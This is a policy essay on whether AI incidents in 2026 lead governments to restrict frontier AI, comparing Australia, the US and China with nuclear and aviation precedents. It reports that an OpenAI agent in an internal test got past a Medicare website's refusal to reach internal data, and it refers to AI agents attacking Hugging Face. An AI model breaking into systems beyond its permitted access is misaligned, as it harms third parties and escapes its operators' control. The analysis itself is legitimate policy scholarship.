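While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found an earlier case. On 18 June, one of its agents was looking up Australian spending on medicines for an internal test. When a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, refused it some information, the agent found a way in. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

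None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury. The Medicare breach also doesn't fully meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because policymakers and the public did not learn of it at the same time. The company responsible for such a breach largely decides when everyone else finds out. OpenAI discovered this one in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public address. The prime minister announced it two weeks later. An OpenAI executive agreed that Australian officials might never have discovered the breach without that email.

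Reporting laws could change that, but only for events they count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the definitions in use. One public database includes events in which AI nearly caused harm, while recent regulations tend to use narrower categories tied to harm. A breach that exposed only file names might qualify for the database but not count under the regulations.

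Governments' responses to these incidents may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a catastrophe. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash but grounded it within days of the second. An AI disaster that killed people could change what voters and veto players want just as quickly, but they might not want a restriction. If a hostile state had used AI to cause the disaster, a government might decide it needed more AI for its own defence.

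### Arguments about warning shots

People who fear an AI catastrophe often call a smaller disaster that might prompt action a "warning shot". An online essay, *Warning shots a theory*, argues that earlier technologies are the wrong comparison because politicians could mostly risk waiting for a disaster before acting, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, perhaps with no smaller one first. It argues that if politicians understood this, an event as mild as the Hugging Face attack could be enough to make them act.

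The argument depends heavily on that "if". A politician who does not already believe that AI could kill everyone can see the same attack as a badly contained test that the company has since fixed, much as some experts explained away Fukushima. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes this objection from within the AI safety movement, arguing that people must understand what a disaster would mean before they can take it as a warning. This fits the nuclear evidence better, since German campaigners had spent decades preparing the public to see Fukushima as relevant to Germany.

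Another essay, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, uses the example of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year, the US Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik pushed US policy towards developing technology faster, and an AI shock that made one country feel it was falling behind could do the same.

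Having a policy ready also matters. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much stronger government action would require better evidence of imminent danger and enough detail about it to write effective rules. A disaster might supply the evidence, but Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict that somebody needs to have worked out the rules beforehand. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, ANI reported.

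Smaller scandals have already produced some rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits incidents involving discrimination, surveillance and secrecy with shifts in AI policy, including a law on AI in job interviews and a California law requiring disclosure when an account is automated. These laws regulated particular uses of AI but did not restrict its development. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, which applies Kingdon's theory to American AI policy, finds that attention to ethics was common in mission statements but much weaker in practice.

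*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies public reactions to the launch of ChatGPT and proposes treating product launches as focusing events too. Launches attract attention, but they have no victims and many people welcome the product, so they give the public much less reason to demand a restriction than accidents do.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) comes closest to a statistical test. It compares reported incidents in the six months before and after particular events. The 17 events for self-driving cars include three fatal crashes. Uber suspended its testing within nine days of a death in Tempe, Arizona. Makers of deepfake tools, which produce realistic fake images or recordings of people, showed no comparable restraint after new releases. According to the study, it matters whether identifiable companies or anonymous users control a technology.

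This is plausible, but the self-driving results do not show it directly. They contain no clear change after the events. The study's explanation is that companies responded so fast that the shock and the response fell in the same period. Another possible explanation is that three crashes are too few to detect an effect. Uber's pause was also voluntary, so it does not show that a crash leads to a binding restriction.

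### Building AI, using it and hosting it

Countries that only flew the 737 MAX grounded it before the United States, which made it. If frontier AI follows this pattern, the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, should be slower to restrict it than countries that only use it. A limit on training new models would mainly hurt a few developers, their investors and their suppliers, who know exactly what they would lose, while a ban on using the models would hurt far more businesses, most of them less severely.

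How much users would lose also depends on how many models a government restricts. If it takes one company's model off the market, customers can switch to a competitor, as airlines could with the 737 MAX. A limit on all frontier models gives every developer a reason to resist, as drug-testing laws did for drug companies.

A country can also have a stake in hosting data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, even if it builds no models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance for large data centres in Australia when they told its parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The pending decisions gave them a good reason to be agreeable, and reporting breaches would be a small burden, so their support is weak evidence of how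 they would respond to a limit on training.

### What people could use instead

A freeze on training more powerful models is easier to accept than a ban on existing ones, because users would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. Narrow systems, which do a single task such as translation, could replace general-purpose models for some uses. People could do much of the rest, though usually more slowly, and only if employers had kept staff who knew how.

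Governments may not need frontier AI for some purposes. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns agencies that AI is making existing weaknesses more dangerous. But it says they should fix basic security problems first and can protect themselves without the most advanced models, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports. Older tools are a less convincing substitute if attackers have newer ones. In November, Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, sounded less sure that Australia could do without frontier AI when he said the country must be able to use the technology to find vulnerabilities before others do.

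Foreign models are another substitute, as are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can download and run the models. If a country banned its own companies' models, users could switch to either. This would make the ban less disruptive for them and might make it easier to pass, but it could also make the ban ineffective. Replacing a nuclear plant with a coal plant removes the risk of a meltdown, although coal has dangers of its own. A foreign model with the same abilities, however, poses much the same risks as the domestic one it replaces. Domestic developers would lose customers without anyone becoming much safer, and they could argue against the ban on those grounds.

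Even a ban that every Australian obeyed would not have prevented the Medicare breach. The agent was running an unreleased model in one of OpenAI's own tests, and it could reach an Australian website without anyone in Australia buying or using it.

### Where the nuclear comparison weakens and where it holds

Governments can close a reactor years after it opens, but they may have only a short time to control an AI model. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, describes how people copy a published model until there is no single holder a government could take it back from. A British parliamentary committee also heard that nobody can reliably recall some models once they have spread widely, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

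The stage at which a restriction applies therefore matters more for AI than it did for nuclear power.

| Restriction on | What it could stop | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Domestic development of more powerful models | Existing models and training abroad |
| Release | Sale or publication of a new model | Accidents during internal tests |
| Use | Particular uses within the country | Harm caused by users or companies abroad |

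The intrusions into Hugging Face and Medicare both happened during tests, so a ban on release would have prevented neither.

International competition is also a bigger obstacle to restricting AI. When Germany closed its reactors, it did not have to worry that France would gain a military advantage by keeping its own. A country that stops training AI may worry that foreign companies and armed forces will overtake it, so several governments could each want a restriction and still refuse to go first. Countries that do not build frontier models worry instead about access to them. An Australian parliamentary committee noted that export controls and suppliers' decisions could affect the country's access to AI, even when they come from close allies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

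The cause of an AI disaster may also be hard to establish. At Fukushima, everyone could see which plant had exploded. OpenAI said it took weeks to investigate the Medicare breach, even though it had built the agent and kept the records. Its wider review of past incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. A criminal or a foreign government would not give investigators such records. While the cause was uncertain, companies could argue that AI was not to blame, and the public might lose interest before anyone proved them wrong.

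The comparison with nuclear power holds better for data centres, which are large, visible and dependent on electricity and planning approval. A proposed data centre gives opponents a place to protest, as Wackersdorf did for German anti-nuclear campaigners. Opponents also have an advantage because a company cannot build without approval. A model already in use, however, can stay in use unless the government acts. Unlike Taiwan's reactors, it has no licence that will lapse, so veto points mostly protect its continued use.

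Refusing a data centre restricts AI only if the company cannot build it elsewhere. A data centre can serve users in other countries, whereas a nuclear reactor can supply only customers connected to it by a power grid. Local opponents may also care more about electricity and water than about AI itself, and may drop their objections if the company supplies its own power.

Opposition to AI is similarly divided. Writers and musicians want payment for their work, residents object to data centres, and safety campaigners fear a catastrophe. A disaster might unite them, but unlike the German anti-nuclear movement, they have no history of campaigning together. An early election could still make a government act faster, but only if voters cared enough about AI to choose a party because of it.

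### Australia's response

Australia is a useful test because an AI agent broke into a government website there and the country has no leading AI developer to protect. The public was also wary of AI before hearing about the breach. In an August survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

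| Date in 2026 | What Australia did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Government promised national AI standards |
| August | Parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI |
| September | Government revealed the Medicare breach and ordered a rapid review |
| 12 October | Committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies |
| 10 November | Government announced mandatory safety rules and a new regulator |
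| Late November | Parliament passed an online safety law that also covers AI chatbots |
| By 2 December | Committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations |

The November plan would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from its rapid review. One was that agencies consider new criminal penalties, including for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

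These measures would count as tighter safety rules, the second step on the scale used for Fukushima. The plan is not a restriction, because companies could keep building and selling frontier models as long as they met the rules. It was not yet law when Parliament finished its sittings for 2026. In September, a minister said that the government would introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites Australia's ABC.

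Australia was already planning AI legislation before the breach. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* describes an earlier Senate inquiry that called for an AI law with stricter testing and transparency requirements. In July, two months before the government learned of the breach, the government promised legislation for early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. That announcement concentrated on data centres' energy use and payments to creative workers. After the breach, the government put much more emphasis on independent testing, incident reports and penalties. The Fukushima accident similarly strengthened policies that already existed in Germany and Belgium.

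Parliament's committee took a similar position in its October letter, which called for security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of companies training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The letter may not show parliament's views independently of the government's, because The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports accusations that the government had vetted it. The committee's final report went further and recommended licences for AI infrastructure such as large data centres, but did not settle who would need one.

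Several factors could explain why Australia did not plan a restriction. The government wanted data centres and AI investment, the next national election was not due until 2028, and the breach had done little damage. Ministers also did not think the country could do without AI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations in September, "We can't ignore AI or prevent it" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). All of these factors favoured leaving AI unrestricted, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. The case does show that a country without a leading AI developer can still choose to tighten safety rules instead of restricting the technology.

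An AI bill might face opposition similar to that against the online safety law. The government had no majority in the Senate, so it needed the Greens, who raised the maximum fine from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue. According to WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law*, the American ambassador objected that the law would burden American companies, and the leader of the opposition promised to repeal it if he won the next election. The United States cannot formally veto Australian law, but its stake in building AI gives it a reason to oppose restrictions in countries that only use the technology.

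## The United States

The United States, whose ambassador objected to Australia's online safety law, is one of the two countries where the leading AI developers are based. Most Americans were worried about AI by the November 2026 election, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. By early December, almost five months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had not passed a law limiting frontier AI.

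### A voluntary accord and a stack of bills

President Trump's administration began with private talks in early August, when officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

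On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI.) According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
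2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees both sets of reports.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

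A voluntary pledge does not count as a restriction, but this one might still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says such commitments can gradually change what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. That could matter if someone sues a developer for negligence.

Trump also reorganised the government's own work on AI. In October, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department then announced a task force whose duties include coordinating the department's AI cases and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

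Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. The table shows the main ones and their status when last reported, between mid-November and early December. It draws mainly on a law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and on *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The second column is an interpretation.

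| Proposal | Kind of measure | What it would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Tighter safety rules | Make large developers able to shut down their systems, and let the government order a shutdown | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Tighter safety rules | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend a model in an emergency | One of its two authors is rewriting it |
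| AI Agent Accountability Act | Tighter safety rules | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers and operators | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Freeze | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Rules for data centres | Change federal permits and protect other customers from data centres' electricity costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it |
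| Chip controls in the annual defence bill | Export ban | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Both parties' House leaders support adding chip restrictions |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most direct response to the Hugging Face attack. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced it in Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

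However, the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a developer offers to others, but the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. American drug law after thalidomide had a similar mismatch, because most of the remedy predated the scandal. Lieu and Moran had probably worked out much of their bill before the attack too, since two days is very little time to write one.

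The FRONTIER Act fits the attack better, because its emergency power covers a company's internal use of a model. But under either act, a member of the president's cabinet would decide whether to use the power. Germany's ministers ordered reactors closed within days because they wanted to close them, but an American president who prefers voluntary agreements could leave an emergency power unused.

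### Arguments for light rules and for binding ones

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to do no more than meet the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise compete on safety. He also doubts that officials could use a kill switch fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and fears that they could abuse it to silence people.

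Thierer also worries about foreign competition. American law does not apply to Chinese systems, so he thinks strict rules would put American developers at a disadvantage. His example is commercial drones. The United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

Supporters of binding rules reply that AI has changed. Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so companies must be able to stop them and the government needs clear authority to make companies do so. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a seat in the House, wants safety standards that outsiders verify, fines for breaking them and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with their proposed pause. The Leadership Now Project, a business group,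 has also called for binding rules, including mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

Thierer's point about competition is much stronger against a pause than against a kill switch. A developer that stops training could quickly fall behind, but keeping the ability to turn a system off should be a fairly small burden for a large company. His point about a false baseline assumes that companies already compete on safety. If they do, that competition did not prevent agents at two of the leading companies from breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026. However, a kill switch would do nothing about models that people have already copied.

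### The money at stake

A fall in the value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives an idea of how much American investors could lose. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump and his vice-president pressed the board to take Huang back, and it had done so by 23 November. If one executive's resignation could cause such a loss, a law limiting AI training would presumably worry investors too, and many Americans own shares through their pension funds.

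The federal government also has a financial stake in AI regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate is better evidence of the industry's argument than of what state laws cost.

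Nvidia's lobbying shows both the value and the limits of access to a president. Huang spent months lobbying the administration to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and in December 2025 it agreed. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Then the spy scandal gave both parties in Congress a reason to tighten the rules again. The scandal may therefore lead to a restriction on American technology sooner than the Hugging Face attack does, although an export ban limits only what companies can sell to China, not what they build at home.

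American AI companies also disagree about regulation, and two political networks represent the opposing sides. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

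A company may ask for rules because it is worried, because it expects to cope with them better than its rivals, or both. DuPont had both reasons to support limits on CFCs, but it also expected to sell the substitute. Anthropic would have nothing comparable to sell if the government paused AI development. According to NDTV Profit, both political networks enthusiastically promote AI. The split in the industry probably makes it easier to pass laws requiring audits and incident reports, but it helps much less in passing a freeze.

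### What could replace American AI

The emergency powers in the Kill Switch and FRONTIER acts are easier to accept than a general pause because users can switch between competing models. After a general pause, the most advanced new models might be Chinese. Republicans put great weight on staying ahead of China, but that argument seems to have moved officials more than voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said after the election that the message to "beat China" had not resonated "at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

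Companies can also build data centres elsewhere. The Cato Institute, which opposes a national ban on them, warns that local bans will cost American communities investment. It mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and Elon Musk's idea of putting data centres in space. Google may have had other reasons for choosing Malaysia.

### What Americans oppose

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cite another exit poll result, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These figures make AI look like one of the main issues of the election.

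Other polls suggest that few people based their vote on AI. The Cato Institute cites an October survey in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres their most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they came tenth out of 11. These results are compatible with the exit polls, since a voter can call many issues major and still decide mainly on the cost of living. But a politician who ignores worries about AI may lose fewer votes than the exit polls imply.

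The most concrete opposition is to data centres. On election day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. The movement may be less national than these totals suggest, because 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio. Some measures banned or suspended construction, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

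Many of these voters were probably thinking about electricity, water and land. Jobs are another common worry, and some people fear AI could kill everyone. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. An exit poll question that combines "AI and data centers" cannot show which of these concerns mattered to a voter.

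The difference affects what Congress is likely to restrict. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect people from higher electricity costs, while the Kill Switch Act stayed in committee. The No Harm Data Centers Act, a House bill, would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy but would still let companies train the same models.

Local fights can still build a movement with wider aims, as the occupation of the Wyhl site did in West Germany. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by campaigning against a local data centre, and also called for a pause in AI development. Sanders has treated the ballot measures as a reason for a national ban on data centres. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centres as connected. If he is right, opponents of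 data centres may become allies of people who fear a catastrophe, but the alliance is very new.

### The path of a federal bill

A bill to restrict AI can fail at several stages.

- **Committee.** Most bills never get past one. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Some Democrats want a special panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.
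- **The Senate.** Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans.
- **The president.** Trump can veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats, so they would need up to 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate.
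- **The courts.** Thierer argues that rules aimed at an information technology could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, has also warned that overly restrictive rules could lead to legal challenges.

The number of stages a bill must pass matters less than what the people at each stage want, as Tsebelis would expect. Republicans helped write the Kill Switch and FRONTIER acts, so 60 Senate votes for audits and incident reports seem possible. Trump has accepted outside auditors in the accord, but he might not sign a law requiring them. A pause has much less Republican support, and he could veto it too.

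Congress sometimes gets around these obstacles by attaching a proposal to a bill it has to pass, usually the annual defence bill, which is why supporters of chip controls want to put them there. Lieu hoped instead to pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Bills not passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to start again. Lieu will be in a better position to do so because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

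### Deadlock leaves state laws standing

Opponents of regulation also need Congress to act if they want to get rid of state laws, which generally stay in force unless a federal statute overrides them (pre-emption). Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A pre-emption law would normally need 60 votes too.

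| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress tried again | No law passed |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | Department sued over Colorado's law |
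| March 2026 | White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law passed |
| June 2026 | House draft would have overridden state laws for three years | Its authors replaced it with the narrower FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Commission asked for public comments |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covers the second attempt, and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covers the House draft. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers the executive branch's later moves. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws.

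The 99–1 vote shows how little support a complete override had, even in a Republican-majority Senate. The Democrats' victory makes a complete override even less likely. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, originally agreed to stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, she instead proposed a "floor", which would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones in place. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

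State laws can be weakened even if Congress does nothing. Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced its AI law with a weaker one. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

Elsewhere, states have kept adding rules. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. After the midterms, 30 of the 50 governors will be Democrats, and the party took full control of six more states. Some Republicans also support state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He opposes even a three-year federal override because three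 years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Companies dislike following different rules in different states. Schruers says the expense could drive smaller businesses out of some states. The Cato Institute objects that one state's law can become a national rule in practice, because developers do not usually make a separate model for each state. That is a fair complaint from a company's point of view, but it also gives the industry a reason to accept federal rules. Lieu has asked companies whether they would rather have the federal government regulate them or "50 states". Under Trahan's version, companies might have to follow both federal and state rules.

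Most of these state rules are about safety and disclosure, and would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Deadlock in Congress preserves both the tighter safety rules in some states and developers' freedom to build such models.

### The midterms and the money

In the congressional elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Both AI networks had spent heavily through super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

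| Network | What it wants | Spending | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races undecided |

NDTV Profit published these figures in the week of the election. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs in House and Senate races. Spending on other contests may explain part of the gap. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

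Leading the Future's 85% win rate mostly reflects its choice of races rather than a triumph for light regulation. A group that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight who lost would still have a win rate of 83%. Stan reports that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

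Candidates backed by the industry did badly in the few close races. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be called. But that count combines two industries, and cryptocurrency groups spent over $64 million on a single race in Ohio.

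The election results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won almost everywhere, so a group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to lose regardless of what voters thought of AI. A Democratic primary in New York in June is also hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, an author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a victory for light regulation.

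Donating to a candidate in a safe seat can still be worthwhile if the donor wants access. Donors who want to stop a bill need only a few allies at one stage, while supporters of regulation need to get a bill through every stage. Those allies may not be reliable, though. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's biggest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won.

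### From January 2027 to the 2028 election

The summer of 2026 was a good test of whether an approaching election makes governments more likely to restrict a technology. The Hugging Face attack came less than four months before the midterms, when voters were already uneasy about AI. Trump responded with a voluntary accord five weeks before election day, and Congress passed no limit on frontier AI. His party's majorities were at stake, though he was not up for election himself. One explanation is that AI posed little electoral risk because very few voters ranked it as their top issue, and another is that the attack killed nobody.

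The new Congress will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to regulate them, because hearings do not need Trump's signature. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised to look into safety incidents, data centres and Nvidia. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future AI incidents quickly. That would give Congress its own account of each incident, and possibly proposals.

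Schruers, Butler and Fiefia disagree about most of AI policy, but when they discussed it on 1 December, none of them expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. By then the 2028 campaign will be approaching. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson thinks AI safety will be a litmus test for candidates of both parties. He has an interest in saying so, and public attention could fade in two years if nothing else goes wrong. Democrats may also decide that a popular bill Trump vetoes would help their campaign more than a weak one he signs.

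Trump cannot run for a third term, so a new president will take office in January 2029. Until then, unless Trump changes his position, supporters of a binding limit will need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

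## China, the European Union and Britain

As long as Trump opposes a limit on AI, supporters in the United States need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to pass one. China's leaders could impose one within days, as they did for new nuclear reactors in 2011. The European Commission can already block individual models, and a British prime minister with a large majority could get the same power from Parliament. China, the EU and Britain all ban some uses of AI, but by early December 2026 none had limited the development of frontier models.

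### China

The State Council, China's cabinet, stopped approving new reactors on 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake in Japan, and ordered safety inspections of existing plants and building sites. On 24 October 2012, it lifted the freeze only for a small number of coastal plants, which had to meet newer safety standards. It continued to bar reactors inland, where an accident could contaminate rivers that supply drinking water to millions of people. The inland ban outlasted the freeze by more than a decade, even though companies had already prepared three inland sites.

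China's freeze on new reactors disrupted the industry less than it might seem, because work continued on those already under construction. From 2022 to 2025, the government approved ten or eleven reactors every year. It kept only the restriction on inland sites, which was the easiest part to accept because the industry could build on the coast instead.

A freeze on AI would conflict with a higher priority for China, which is to spread AI through its economy. A plan the State Council published in August 2025 sets a target of over 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. China also has several leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it has a large stake in both making and using AI. The Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, told the news agency AFP that deliberately slowing AI down is not part of China's main policy. Its analysts added that a further slowdown is hard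 to justify at home because American export controls have already held the Chinese industry back for years. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa published AFP's analysis.

If China froze new AI models, users there would mostly turn to older Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a freeze there would send fewer customers to American companies than a freeze in Europe would. A short freeze should therefore be bearable, but a long one would leave Chinese companies and the armed forces with ageing models while American models improved.

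China has no green party or competitive national elections, but its officials worry about unrest. In July 2013, officials in the southern city of Jiangmen cancelled a planned uranium-processing plant a day after residents marched against it. In 2016, officials in Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, also after protests. The protests stopped individual projects but not the national nuclear programme. Data centres could face local protests too, but there is little sign of wider opposition to AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap could be smaller, because the survey was online and people in China may be reluctant to criticise a government priority.

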